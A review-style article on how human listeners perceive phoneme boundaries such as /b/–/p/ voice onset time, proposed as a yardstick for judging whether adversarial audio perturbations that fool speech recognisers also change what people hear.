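# Human phoneme boundaries as a test of adversarial audio

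## Phonemes, speech recognisers and adversarial examples

An adversarial audio example is a recording slightly altered so that a speech recogniser, a system that turns audio into text, transcribes it wrongly. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) add a small amount of noise to a clip of a person saying "yes". The recogniser, which sorts one-second clips into a handful of spoken commands, labels the altered clip "no", but a person listening to it still hears "yes".

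A listener's answer of "yes" is not enough to show that the recogniser is at fault, because it does not show how close the choice was. The noise might have made the word less clear to people as well, with the recogniser's output changing before their answers did. To find out whether people also find such a recording ambiguous, one needs to know how far the sound is from the point where they would hear a different word. Phoneticians have measured such distances for decades, usually with words much more alike than "yes" and "no", which have no speech sound in common.

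### From /b/ to /p/

A phoneme is a speech sound that distinguishes words in a language. "Beach" and "peach" differ only in their first phonemes, which linguists write between slashes as /b/ and /p/. Each phoneme covers a range of actual sounds. English speakers release a puff of air after the /k/ of "kit" but not after the /k/ of "skill", and most never notice because this difference doesn't distinguish any English words. It does distinguish words in Icelandic, so the two sounds are separate phonemes there.

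To make either /b/ or /p/, a speaker closes the lips to block the air for a moment, then releases it. The difference lies in the vocal folds, which are in the larynx. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) classes [b] as voiced, meaning that the folds vibrate, and [p] as unvoiced. At the start of an English word, the difference is largely one of timing. After the lips open, the vibration starts almost at once for /b/ and noticeably later for /p/. This delay, measured in milliseconds, is called voice onset time (VOT). In American English, according to *Congruent aero-tactile stimuli bias perception of voicing continua*, VOT tends to be longer the further from the lips the speaker blocks the air, and it also varies with the neighbouring sounds.

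Since VOT is a quantity, a synthesiser can produce the values in between. A continuum is a series of recordings that changes in small steps from one phoneme to another. *Transformation of a temporal speech cue to a spatial neural code*, a study of the auditory cortex, uses a continuum of six syllables that differ only in the timing of the voicing, from /ba/ at 0 ms to /pa/ at 50 ms. The steps are all 10 ms, but what people hear changes unevenly. Listeners mostly label the syllables at 0, 10 and 20 ms as /ba/ and those at 30, 40 and 50 ms as /pa/.

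The identification function gives, for each step, the share of trials on which listeners chose a particular label. For /pa/, this share starts near zero, rises steeply and levels off near one. The phoneme boundary is the point where the two labels are equally likely, which for these syllables is somewhere between 20 and 30 ms. The boundary depends on the listener as well as the sound. *Allophonic perception of VOT contrasts in Spanish children with dyslexia* puts it at about 30 ms for English and about 0 ms for Spanish and French, so a syllable with a VOT of 15 ms falls on the /b/ side for an English listener and on the /p/ side for a Spanish one.

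A sound is ambiguous between /b/ and /p/ when listeners' labels are split between the two, and most ambiguous when the split is even. A sound can be noisy or unpleasant without being ambiguous. Someone on a bad telephone line may hear a lot of hiss and still have no doubt that the word was "beach" rather than "peach".

### How a recogniser chooses its output

The recogniser in the "yes" example is of a very simple kind. For every clip it computes one score between 0 and 1 for each label it knows, and it outputs the label with the highest score. Systems that transcribe whole sentences do the same thing many times over. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft chapter of their textbook, describe a common design. The system cuts the audio into frames, one every 10 ms, and produces text one letter or short chunk at a time. At each position it gives every candidate a probability, which depends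 on the audio and on the text it has already produced. The probability of a whole transcript is the product of these:

p(y₁, …, yₙ | X) = p(y₁ | X) × p(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, X)

Here X is the audio and y₁ to yₙ are the letters. The simplest procedure takes the most probable letter at each position. Others keep several candidate transcripts and compare them at the end, sometimes using a second model trained only on text. Either way, the choice between "beach" and "peach" depends partly on the consonant and partly on which strings of letters are common. These systems do not have to represent phonemes, but hybrid recognisers represent them explicitly. In these, as Markert of the research institute Fraunhofer AISEC explains in an introduction to the subject, one network turns audio into phonemes and a separate language model turns the phonemes into words.

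A recogniser's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which it scores two outputs, such as "beach" and "peach", equally. The recogniser prints whichever word scores higher, so close to the boundary a very small change in the audio is enough to change the text. You can't tell from the text how close the audio was to the boundary, because the recogniser prints "beach" whether it gives the word a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. Similarly, a listener may give the same answer whether they are certain or nearly guessing.

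The decision boundary is the recogniser's counterpart to the phoneme boundary, but it has far more dimensions. A one-second clip at a common sampling rate consists of 16,000 numbers, which makes it a point in a 16,000-dimensional space, and the decision boundary is a surface in that space. A VOT continuum is a single row of points through the space. The row crosses the surface at a particular VOT, in milliseconds, which can be compared with the listener's boundary. But the surface also extends in thousands of other directions, most of which match no feature a phonetician would name. A clip of "beach" can therefore cross to the "peach" side without any change in its VOT.

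### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a recording, computed to make a recogniser err. In *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, Vadillo and Santana (2020) write the altered recording as x′ = x + v, where x is a recording that the model f classifies correctly and v is the perturbation. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, f(x′) ≠ f(x). In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong answer t in advance and succeeds only if f(x′) = t. If the recording is "beach", an untargeted attack succeeds with any other output, such as "each" or "speech", while an attack with "peach" as its target succeeds only with "peach". The target can also be a phrase unlike the original. In Markert's illustration, a person hears "good morning" and the recogniser outputs "delete all data".

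*Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues, 2019) describes one method as adding up small changes that push the input to the decision boundary. An adversarial perturbation differs from ordinary noise of the same loudness because the attacker usually finds its direction from the recogniser's internal calculations or scores.

The formulas above leave out human perception, which the usual definitions add as a separate condition. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, explains adversarial examples with an altered image that a model misclassifies while people still recognise the original class. Vadillo and Santana go further and make it "a necessary requirement" that the perturbation be imperceptible, though they add that the field has no well-established specification of what that involves. So anyone who calls a recording an adversarial example in this sense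 is making a claim about what people hear, possibly one that nobody has checked.

### What "imperceptible" can mean

Alzantot and colleagues call the added noise imperceptible and also write that a human will observe it as background noise. Both statements make sense if "imperceptible" means that the noise does not change the word. They contradict each other if it means that nobody can hear the noise. Across the literature the term covers at least three claims:

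- Listeners cannot detect the change. Given the altered recording and the original, they cannot tell which is which.
- Listeners still hear the same phonemes and words. This is label preservation.
- Listeners cannot understand the hidden message, meaning the text that the attacker wants the recogniser to output.

Label preservation often holds where the change is easy to hear. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, are unusually direct about this. They aim for "harmlessness" rather than "true imperceptibility", compare their noise to that of a café or a street, and collect separate ratings for audio quality and for whether the content has stayed the same. *TransferBreaker* (2026) describes a fainter case, with a perturbation that has about one five-hundredth of the energy of the speech. It may be just audible as a hiss in the pauses between words, while a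 computed index of intelligibility stays close to its maximum. (The index is a formula applied to the audio, so it is a prediction about listeners and no substitute for asking them.)

When testing altered speech, it is easy to confuse whether people can understand the words with whether they notice the alteration. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) supports a claim of "perceptual stealthiness" by having people transcribe the altered speech. Accurate transcripts are good evidence that the words survived, but a person can transcribe a sentence perfectly and still notice something wrong with the recording. By contrast, *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) uses "imperceptible" in its strict sense and has people compare the altered audio with the clean original.

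Listeners can also miss a hidden message in a recording that plainly sounds odd. Some attackers embed voice commands in songs. In the listening tests that Vadillo and Santana review, almost nobody heard speech in these songs, but a considerable share of people noticed an abnormal noise. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) asked listeners about these separately, first whether they heard anything abnormal and only then whether they heard any words. Attacks that must still work when played from a loudspeaker are especially likely to sound odd. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, describes them as typically detectable by human hearing.

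In a garbled command, listeners can hear neither the hidden message nor the original words. The attacker starts with an ordinary spoken command and removes the acoustic features that the recogniser does not use. According to *Can you hear me now?* (2020), the researchers behind these sounds describe them as valid commands to the machine and meaningless noise to people. Alzantot and colleagues do not count them as adversarial examples, because strange noise can arouse suspicion and a proper adversarial example should sound harmless.

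DolphinAttack, which Alzantot and colleagues also set apart, exploits a quirk of microphones to deliver a voice command at frequencies above human hearing. Listeners neither detect nor understand the command, but label preservation does not hold either, because they hear no words that could stay the same. If someone instead mixed a quiet but audible voice saying "delete all data" under a recording of "good morning", label preservation would hold, because listeners would still hear the greeting, but they would also hear the command.

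For ordinary speech recordings, undetectability is the strongest of these claims. If listeners cannot tell two recordings apart, they cannot be reliably hearing "beach" in one and "peach" in the other, because that difference would let them tell the recordings apart. But listeners who hear the same word in both recordings may still notice other differences. Undetectability also guarantees only that nothing has changed for the listener. If the original recording was already at the phoneme boundary, listeners would split evenly between the two words both before and after the attack, and it would be inaccurate to say that they "still hear the correct word".

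### Shared ambiguity or a machine-specific effect

Suppose a perturbation makes a recogniser transcribe a recording of "beach" as "peach". Under the hypothesis of shared ambiguity, sounds that are uncertain for the recogniser are also uncertain for people, so moving the consonant towards the recogniser's decision boundary also moves it towards the listener's phoneme boundary. Listeners should then answer "peach" more often than they do for the original, and they should be most divided over the sounds that the recogniser scores as a near tie. If the effect is instead specific to the machine, the perturbation changes the recogniser's output but not what listeners hear. The identification function for the perturbed sounds should then match the one for the originals, with the boundary at the same VOT.

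Audible hiss is consistent with both hypotheses, so whether listeners notice the perturbation cannot distinguish between them. Hiss does complicate the measurement, because any noise can make a consonant harder to identify. The fair comparison is with matched noise, which has the same level and spectrum as the perturbation but is not designed to fool a recogniser. If matched noise shifts listeners towards "peach" as much as the perturbation does, they are responding to noise in general, and whatever in the perturbation fools the machine has no special effect on them.

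Many attacks push a sound well past the decision boundary, until the recogniser gives "peach" a score close to 1. The sound is then no longer ambiguous to the recogniser, so human listeners match it only if they plainly hear "peach". If they plainly hear "beach", the effect at that strength is specific to the machine, even if a weaker version of the same perturbation was ambiguous to both.

Most writing on the subject assumes that the effect is specific to machines. Markert states that human and machine can very rarely be fooled at the same time, but the work she cites is weak support for a general statement about speech. It is about images, and its title describes adversarial examples that fool both computer vision and people who have little time to look.

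Playing people a perturbed recording and asking which word they heard can easily miss a real effect. Suppose a perturbation changed what people hear as much as an extra 10 ms of VOT would. On the six-step continuum described earlier, a syllable at 0 ms would sound like the one at 10 ms, and listeners would still call it /ba/. The same shift would move the syllable at 20 ms across the boundary, and most listeners would call it /pa/. Typical adversarial recordings start from clear speech, far from any phoneme boundary, where a shift of this size is hardest to detect.

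## How listeners divide a range of sounds into phonemes

English listeners label syllables with VOTs of 0 and 10 ms as /ba/, but phoneticians have argued since the 1950s about whether listeners can hear a difference between the two. A perturbation that doesn't change the label changes nothing for listeners if the label is all they hear, but it may change quite a lot if they hear more than that.

### Naming sounds and comparing them

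Phoneticians use two kinds of task to study how listeners divide a range of sounds into phonemes. In an identification task, the listener hears one sound at a time and names it. The experimenter plays each step of a continuum many times in a shuffled order and counts the answers for each step to get the identification function. The task is usually a forced choice, in which the listener must pick one of a few given answers, such as /ba/ or /pa/, even when none seems right.

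In a discrimination task, the listener compares sounds without having to name them. In the classic version, the ABX test, the listener hears two different steps of the continuum, A and B, then X, which repeats one of them, and says which one X matches. Someone who hears no difference between A and B will be right half the time. Pollack and Pisoni, in *On the comparison between identification and discrimination tests in speech perception* (1971), say one strength of the test is that the experimenter never has to tell people what sort of difference to listen for. Few people could follow an instruction to choose the syllable with the longer VOT. Running the test on pairs from all along the continuum shows where people hear small differences well and where they miss them.

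Speech seemed to be an exception to two patterns in how people perceive most things. The first is that people can compare things much more easily than they can name them. For example, someone with no musical training can hear that two notes differ in pitch without being able to name either. The second is that accuracy tends to change smoothly along a range, with no point where small differences suddenly become easier to notice.

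### The 1957 experiment

Liberman, Harris, Hoffman and Griffith gave listeners both tasks with the same sounds in *The discrimination of speech sounds within and across phoneme boundaries* (1957). The sounds formed a continuum from /b/ through /d/ to /g/. All three consonants are voiced, but the speaker blocks the air at the lips for /b/, just behind the upper teeth for /d/ and at the back of the mouth for /g/. As the mouth opens from the consonant into the vowel, the resonant frequencies of the vocal tract, called formants, glide to new values. The direction and size of the glide in the second-lowest formant help listeners identify the consonant.

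The researchers synthesised 14 syllables in which this glide changed in equal steps, from /be/ through /de/ to /ge/ (the vowel is roughly that of "bay"). Listeners labelled the first few syllables /be/, then switched quickly to /de/ at around the fourth and to /ge/ at around the ninth or tenth. In the ABX test, they compared syllables that were one, two or three steps apart. Accuracy rose with the distance, but at every distance it tended to peak near the two places where the labels changed. Two syllables on either side of a boundary were easier to tell apart than two from the middle of a category, although the physical difference was the same. *Categorical perception* (Goldstone and Hendrickson, 2009) reproduces these results.

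Liberman and colleagues concluded that an English-speaking adult's phoneme categories influence which differences between speech sounds the adult can hear. In the strong form of their hypothesis, categorical perception, listeners can tell speech sounds apart only to the extent that they label them differently, so two sounds that always get the same label would be indistinguishable. In the opposing view, gradient perception, listeners choose a label but also keep fine acoustic detail within the category, so one /b/ can sound closer to /p/ than another /b/ does.

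### Predicting discrimination from labels

The strong hypothesis is precise enough to yield numbers. An identification function usually has the shape of a logistic curve, which gives the probability P that a listener labels a sound with a VOT of v as /pa/:

P(v) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(v − b)))

Here b is the phoneme boundary. When v equals b, the exponent is zero, so P is 0.5. The slope k determines how abruptly the labels change, from an almost flat curve when k is close to zero to almost a step when k is very large. At the boundary, each extra millisecond of VOT raises P by about k/4.

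Suppose that b is 25 ms and k is 0.3 per ms. Each millisecond near the boundary then adds about 7.5 percentage points to the share of /pa/ answers, which climbs from 10% to 90% over roughly 15 ms. On a six-step continuum from 0 to 50 ms, the labels come out as follows:

| VOT (ms) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled /pa/ | 0.1% | 1.1% | 18.2% | 81.8% | 98.9% | 99.9% |

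To get from labels to ABX scores, assume that listeners keep nothing of a sound except its label. They silently label A, B and X. If A and B have different labels, they choose the one whose label matches X. If A and B have the same label, they guess. Writing pA and pB for the probabilities of labelling A and B as /pa/, their expected accuracy is

P(correct) = 0.5 + 0.5(pA − pB)²

Suppose A is at 20 ms, B is at 30 ms, and X is a repeat of A. On about 67% of trials, the listener labels A as /ba/ and B as /pa/. The listener also labels X as /ba/ on 82% of those trials, which gives a correct answer on 55% of all trials. On 3% of trials, the listener labels A and B the other way round, which adds less than one percentage point. On the remaining 30%, A and B get the same label, and guessing adds 15 points. The total is about 70%, which matches the formula. The difference between the two probabilities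 is squared because the listener uses the labels twice, once to separate A from B and once to match X to the right one.

For tokens at 40 and 50 ms, the probabilities differ by only about 0.01, and the predicted accuracy is 50% to the nearest percentage point. Under the strong hypothesis, then, listeners should hear a 10 ms difference fairly easily across the boundary but be unable to hear it well within a category.

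The size of the predicted discrimination peak depends on the slope of the labeling curve. *Transformation of a temporal speech cue to a spatial neural code* reports a fitted slope of 0.19 for listeners' labels along a /ba/–/pa/ continuum. If that is per millisecond and the boundary is again 25 ms, the predicted accuracy for telling 20 ms from 30 ms drops from 70% to 60%. An experimenter would need many more trials to distinguish 60% from guessing than to distinguish 70%, even though both labeling curves look steep on a graph.

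With three labels, as in the 1957 experiment, the last term becomes a quarter of the sum of the squared differences for all three. Pollack and Pisoni derived this version step by step, then did the same for two other tests. In one, listeners hear two sounds and say whether they are the same. In the other, they hear two pairs, one identical and one not, and say which pair is more alike. The labels-only assumption predicts the same accuracy in all three tests. If listeners score differently on them with the same sounds, something besides the labels must be affecting their answers. Pisoni had already found consistent differences between the ABX test and the test with two pairs.

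### Hearing differences within a category

Even in the 1957 experiment, listeners were more accurate than the formula predicts, although their accuracy curve had roughly the predicted shape, with peaks in the right places. Later experiments nearly always found the same gap in accuracy. Supporters of the hypothesis tended to emphasise the shape. Goldstone and Hendrickson regard categorical perception as an important phenomenon, but they say the strong relation rarely holds, and infer that listeners supplement the label with a richer record of the sound.

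Apfelbaum, Kutlu and colleagues (2022), in *Don't force it! Gradient speech categorization calls for continuous categorization tasks*, attribute the original results in large part to the ABX test. The listener has to compare X with two sounds heard earlier, and the memory of a sound may well fade faster than the memory of a label. A listener who can no longer recall exactly how A and B sounded may still remember that one was /ba/ and the other /pa/. They cite an experiment by Schouten and colleagues (2003) that used the same sounds in several discrimination tasks. The less a task relied on memory, the better people heard differences within a category. In the least demanding task they did well, and their accuracy was unrelated to the boundary. Longer pauses between the sounds made performance more categorical.

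Reaction times also show that differences between sounds in the same category affect listeners. Pisoni and Tash (1974) asked listeners to judge whether two sounds were the same. Listeners took longer to judge two different sounds from one category than two identical sounds.

The steep identification function is weaker evidence for the strong hypothesis than it looks, because a listener who hears clear differences within a category can produce the same labels as one who hears none. If a listener hears VOT as a quantity, with a random error of about 6 ms each time, and answers /pa/ whenever it seems longer than 25 ms, the labels will follow almost exactly the curve in the table. If the same listener can also compare two such impressions directly, a VOT of 50 ms will seem longer than one of 40 ms nearly nine times in ten, whereas the labels-only formula predicts guessing.

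Eye-tracking experiments try to measure what happens before the listener answers. *Moving away from deficiency models*, which is mainly about bilingual listeners, describes one by McMurray and colleagues. People heard a word from a VOT continuum between "beach" and "peach" and clicked on the matching picture while the researchers tracked their eyes. On trials where they clicked on the beach, they looked at the peach more when the VOT was 10 ms than when it was 0 ms, and these looks increased as VOT increased. In the worked example, the share of /pa/ labels at these two steps differs by one percentage point. The clicks alone could not have shown the effect, because the researchers included only trials where people clicked on the beach.

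Brain responses also suggest, though less clearly, that listeners retain acoustic detail when they identify a phoneme. In one experiment with scalp electrodes, listeners categorised spoken words along a VOT continuum. A response about 100 ms after the start of the word varied with VOT regardless of category. Another, at about 450 ms, when listeners were already categorising the word, still varied with VOT within a category. *Neural Decoding Reveals Concurrent Phonemic and Subphonemic Representations of Speech Across Tasks* describes the evidence at around 100 ms as mixed, and reports that brain activity carries information about the phoneme and finer acoustic detail at the same time.

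McMurray (2022), in *The myth of categorical perception*, reviews fifty years of such work and concludes that the evidence rules out the strongest forms of the hypothesis and offers "little strong evidence for any form of it". He attributes the classic pattern to task demands, and argues that listeners preserve fine detail because it lets them process speech more flexibly. *Gradient activation of speech categories facilitates listeners' recovery from lexical garden paths* (2021) supports part of this. People with more gradient perception recovered better when the beginning of a word had suggested the wrong word. But they were no better at understanding speech in noise, so the benefit seems fairly specific.

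McMurray isn't neutral, since he co-wrote the eye-tracking study and much of the recent work with rating scales. But the evidence against the strong hypothesis doesn't depend on his laboratory's work. Several other groups ran the discrimination experiments, and even the earliest experiments found a gap between predicted and observed accuracy.

### What remains of categorical perception

Nobody in this dispute denies that labels change sharply. Even McMurray, Spivey and Aslin, in *Consonant Perception*, write that the existence of sharp categorisation functions is "difficult to contest". How sharply labels change depends on the kind of sound. According to *How musical experience affects tone perception efficiency by musicians*, stop consonants, which a speaker makes by blocking the air completely, have sharp boundaries, and listeners' labels for them predict well which ones they can tell apart.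 Labels change more gradually for vowels and for fricatives, the hissing consonants such as /s/. Any general theory has to explain that difference, and the memory demands of the ABX test don't obviously explain it by themselves.

The auditory-cortex study found that separate groups of neurons represented the two labeled categories by how strongly they responded. This is good evidence that the brain sorts /ba/ from /pa/ in its auditory areas, and not only when the listener presses a button. The neurons may still preserve differences within each category, because a group that responds mainly to short VOTs can respond more strongly to some of them than to others.

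A weaker form of the hypothesis is that people discriminate better across a boundary than within a category. Goldstone and Hendrickson cite comparisons between languages in its favour. Speakers of a language in which a difference separates two phonemes generally hear that difference more easily than speakers of a language in which it doesn't. But some boundaries may lie where hearing is naturally sharper, since four-month-old infants are already more sensitive to differences in the same regions where adults are.

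Experiments on animals suggest that such a boundary doesn't depend on language. Kuhl and Miller (1978) trained four chinchillas to respond differently to syllables at 0 and 80 ms of VOT, then tested them on the steps in between. The animals' boundaries did not differ significantly from those of human listeners, though their identification functions were slightly shallower. Later researchers had some difficulty replicating this kind of work. If the result is right, it is evidence against Liberman's explanation that categorical perception occurs because listeners refer to how they would produce the sound themselves, but not against the existence of the sharp boundary.

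Gradient perception does not rule out phonemes either. *Phonemes*, a defence of the concept, argues that it is premature to reject them just because fine phonetic detail affects how people identify words. A listener can recognise a /b/ and also notice that it is a poor one. A long-standing compromise holds that listeners keep both a category and a faster-fading memory of the sound, which they use when the categories don't help. This would explain why people do better than the labels-only formula predicts, and why longer pauses bring them closer to its predictions.

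If a listener gives a perturbed sound the same label as the original, an experimenter could infer that the listener heard no change only if the strong form were true. The weaker form implies at most that some changes are harder to hear than others.

### Rating scales and inconsistent answers

Forced choice also has a problem, because the slope of the identification function has more than one explanation. Suppose a sound is 30% of the way from "beach" to "peach", and a listener hears it as mostly "beach" but partly "peach". If the listener always gives the likelier answer, the share of "peach" answers will be zero, and the function will look steep. If the listener instead gives each answer in proportion to how well it fits, the share will be 30%, and the function will look shallow. Another listener might hear every sound as clearly "beach" or clearly "peach", but with enough random error to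 hear this one as "peach" in 30% of trials. This listener's function will also look shallow, even though their perception is entirely categorical.

Measuring how much the answers vary can't distinguish these cases, because in a two-way choice the average determines the variation. If 30% of the answers are of one kind, the other 70% are always of the other kind.

A rating scale avoids this problem by letting the listener answer anywhere on a line. In *The consistency of categorization-consistency in speech perception*, Kim, McMurray and colleagues (2025) placed pictures of the two words at the ends of a line on a screen, and the listener clicked at the point that best matched the sound. If 0 stands for "beach" and 100 for "peach", the gradient listener will click close to 30 every time. The listener with noisy categories will click near 0 on seven trials in ten and near 100 on the other three.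 Both average about 30, but the gradient listener's ratings are much more tightly bunched. Kim and colleagues call this tightness categorisation consistency, and estimate it separately from the slope.

In their experiment, 68 adult speakers of American English rated sounds from eight continua, including "beach"–"peach", "bet"–"bat" and "sip"–"ship". Each continuum had nine steps, and each listener rated every step six times, making 432 trials in all. The experiment tested whether slope and consistency are traits of the listener or depend on the pair of sounds. Earlier work had cast doubt on slope as a trait of the listener, since a person's slope for /b/ and /p/ did not predict their slope for /s/ and "sh". Consistency looks more stable, and *Longitudinal Changes in the Structure of Speech Categorization Across School Age Years* (Kutlu, Kim and McMurray, 2025) cites Kim and colleagues' work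 as evidence that it is a robust individual trait.

Kutlu and colleagues used rating scales to follow 225 children over four years, starting when they were in first, second or third grade. The children rated sounds from five continua of seven steps each. As they got older, the slopes of their rating functions became shallower and their ratings became more consistent. This is the expected direction of development if adults' perception is gradient. In forced-choice studies, identification functions instead get steeper until at least the age of 12, and researchers had generally taken this to mean that children's perception becomes more categorical.

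The two sets of findings can both be right. Younger children answer less consistently, and inconsistent answers flatten the function in a forced-choice task. As their answers become more consistent, the function gets steeper even if the categories behind it are becoming more gradient. In an earlier experiment with people aged 7 to 18, the older participants' clicks followed a steeper function, but their eye movements were more sensitive to fine differences in the sound.

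Researchers have also interpreted shallow functions in people with dyslexia as a sign of weak phoneme categories. A study of children with dyslexia or a language disorder used rating scales and linked these conditions to less consistent answers, but not to a difference in slope.

Rating scales have weaknesses too. Someone who dislikes giving in-between answers may click near the ends of the line whatever they hear, and so look more categorical than they are. Because of this sort of possibility, Kim and colleagues gave their participants questionnaires on anxiety, impulsivity and autistic traits. Earlier studies had found no significant relationship between the slope of people's ratings and their working memory or self-control, which is somewhat reassuring. But listeners have unlimited time to consider their ratings, so eye movements are probably a better guide to how they process a word while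 hearing it.

### What an unchanged label leaves open

With the example values, a perturbation equivalent to an extra 10 ms of VOT would raise the share of "peach" answers to a clear "beach" at 0 ms from 0.1% to 1.1%. An experimenter who played the altered recording a hundred times would expect about one "peach" answer, and might well dismiss it as an accidental response. Yet the same change in VOT made people look more at the picture of the peach. Listeners might also rate the altered recording as slightly closer to "peach", and might be able to tell it from the original in a comparison that relied little on memory.

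An unchanged label does not show that listeners heard no change, or even that the consonant sounds as much like a /b/ as it did before. Changes in labeling can also mislead, because a noisy recording can make people's answers less consistent and flatten the identification function without making the consonant sound any more like /p/. Forced-choice labels would show only the flatter curve, whereas ratings could show whether listeners' clicks on the scale had shifted toward /p/ or only become more scattered.

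Forced choice is still a good way to find the boundary. Apfelbaum and colleagues mainly argue against reading too much into slopes, but they call using forced choice to measure changes in a boundary "uncontroversial". If listeners switch from "beach" to "peach" at 25 ms in one condition and at 20 ms in another, the boundary has moved by 5 ms, whether their perception is categorical or gradient.

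## How context and experience shift a listener's phoneme boundary

A listener's phoneme boundary can move by several milliseconds even when the consonant stays the same. It depends on the languages the listener knows, the rest of the word, the speed of the speech and what the listener has just heard. A recording of "beach" can therefore be clear to one person and ambiguous to another before anyone has perturbed it.

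### The listener's languages

In *The voicing dimension*, the classic comparison between languages, Lisker and Abramson synthesised 37 syllables with voice onset times (VOTs) from −150 to 150 ms. A negative VOT means the vocal folds start vibrating before the release, as they do for a Spanish /b/. A Spanish /p/ has a VOT of zero or slightly more, so it is similar to an English /b/. Five speakers of Latin American Spanish, twelve of American English and eight of Thai labelled the syllables with the letters of their own languages. The Spanish speakers switched labels at lower VOTs than the English speakers did.

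Abramson and Lisker, in *Voice-timing perception in Spanish word-initial stops*, then tested twelve Spanish speakers and set their boundaries beside the earlier English ones:

| Consonants | Spanish boundary (ms) | English boundary (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| /b/–/p/ (lips) | 14 | 25 |
| /d/–/t/ (tip of the tongue) | 22 | 35 |
| /g/–/k/ (back of the tongue) | 24 | 42 |

These values differ from the usual figures of 30 ms for English and 0 ms for Spanish, which *Emergence of category-level sensitivities in non-native speech sound learning* (Myers, 2014) credits to Lisker and Abramson. Zero is closer to the gap between the VOTs that Spanish speakers produce for the two phonemes. Lisker and Abramson noticed that their listeners switched at higher values than that, and suspected that some other feature of the synthesised consonants was wrong. The twelve later listeners had also all studied English,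 and most were living in the United States, which may have raised their boundaries. A syllable with a VOT of 15 ms is a fairly clear /p/ to a Spanish speaker if the Spanish boundary is 0 ms, but almost perfectly ambiguous if it is 14 ms.

Individual listeners differ more than the Spanish and English averages do. On the same /b/–/p/ series, one Spanish speaker switched at 22 ms and another at −15 ms, a difference of 37 ms, which is more than three times the gap between the averages. A third listener had no single /g/–/k/ boundary and gave both answers between −8 and 20 ms.

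People who know two languages can shift their phoneme boundary when told which one they are hearing. Gonzales, Byers-Heinlein and Lotto (2019), in *How bilinguals perceive speech depends on which language they think they're hearing*, told French–English and Spanish–English bilinguals that some nonsense syllables were the beginnings of words in one of their languages. Both groups' /b/–/p/ boundaries moved to suit the language named. Lozano-Argüelles, Fernández Arroyo and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptually cued perceptual categorization in adult L2 learners*, repeated the test with 119 native English speakers, whose Spanish ranged from none to near-native. Each person labelled the same 14 syllables in two sessions, after recorded instructions that differed only in the word "English" or "Spanish". For someone with an average Spanish vocabulary, the boundary was about 3.7 ms lower in the "Spanish"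 session, but the estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no shift. There is stronger evidence that the shift grew with the listener's Spanish vocabulary.

### Words and permitted sequences

Ganong (1980) placed sounds from a /d/–/t/ continuum before "-ash", where only /d/ makes a word ("dash"), and before "-ask", where only /t/ does ("task"). Listeners labelled the same sound as /d/ more often before "-ash" than before "-ask". Massaro and Cohen (1983), in *Phonological context in speech perception*, note that the ending had the most effect when the voice onset time was most ambiguous.

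The effect of word knowledge on how listeners label a consonant is rather unreliable. McQueen (1989), in *The use of lexical knowledge in phonetic categorisation*, found it overall with edited natural speech, but not in some blocks of trials. Newman, Sawusch and Luce (1997) report that Fox (1984) found it in listeners' slow answers but not in their fast ones. Perhaps people hear the consonant first and the word influences them only when they choose a label. The rival view is that knowledge of words changes how they hear the sound. Kingston, in *Lexical knowledge does not improve discriminability*, found that the word shifted both the labels and the point where listeners discriminated best, but did not make the sounds easier to tell apart overall. The shift in discrimination doesn't show which view is right, since listeners can use labels when they compare sounds. Under either view, the word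 changes which consonant listeners say they heard.

Listeners also favour sequences that their language permits. English words can begin with /tr/ and /sl/, but not with /tl/ or /sr/. Massaro and Cohen synthesised seven syllables ranging from /li/ to /ri/ by lowering the starting frequency of the third formant, then put /p/, /t/, /s/ or /v/ in front of each. Listeners answered /r/ most often after /t/ and least often after /s/. The share of /r/ answers fell between these two after /p/, which can precede either sound in English, and after /v/, which can precede neither. Only six students took part, but seven others showed the same pattern in a second experiment.

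Massaro and Cohen model the listener as weighing the sound against its context. Let T be the support, from 0 to 1, that the sound itself gives to /r/, and let C and D be the support that the preceding consonant gives to /r/ and to /l/. The probability of the answer /r/ is then

P(/r/) = T × C / (T × C + (1 − T) × D)

In the model, context that favours /r/ by three to one raises the share of /r/ answers from 50% to 75% when the sound is perfectly ambiguous (T = 0.5), but only from 1% to 3% when the sound is clearly /l/ (T = 0.01). Massaro and Oden had already fitted Ganong's results with a model of the same kind.

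If T follows a logistic curve with slope k, the formula also implies that a context favouring one phoneme by m to one moves the boundary by ln(m)/k. A three-to-one bias would move it by about 3.7 ms of VOT for a listener whose slope is 0.3 per ms, and by 5.8 ms for one whose slope is 0.19, so context should have more influence on people with shallower identification functions. If the first listener has a boundary at 25 ms and hears a sentence that favours "peach" by three to one, the share of "peach" answers would rise from 18% to 40% at a VOT of 20 ms but stay well below 1% at 0 ms.

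### Neighbouring sounds and speaking rate

Neighbouring sounds can move a boundary even when the language allows every sequence involved. Mann (1980) played listeners a continuum from "da" to "ga" after either "al" or "ar", and they answered "ga" more often after "al". One explanation is that listeners allow for the movements of the speaker's tongue. An /l/ tends to draw the following consonant forward in the mouth, making a /g/ slightly more like a /d/, so listeners who expect this accept a more /d/-like sound as /g/. Kingston (2014) argues instead for auditory contrast, in which hearing exaggerates the difference between one sound and the next. His evidence is that non-speech sounds, which involve no tongue movement, also shift how people hear a neighbouring syllable.

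Massaro and Cohen's result is harder to interpret because /t/ and /s/ differ acoustically as well as in which sounds may follow them. They checked whether the third formant of the first consonant mattered and found that it didn't, but they had three listeners in each condition and didn't remove the other acoustic differences. Norrix and Green found that the boundary between /r/ and /l/ also shifts after a /b/. English permits both /br/ and /bl/, so a rule about which sequences are allowed can't easily explain that shift.

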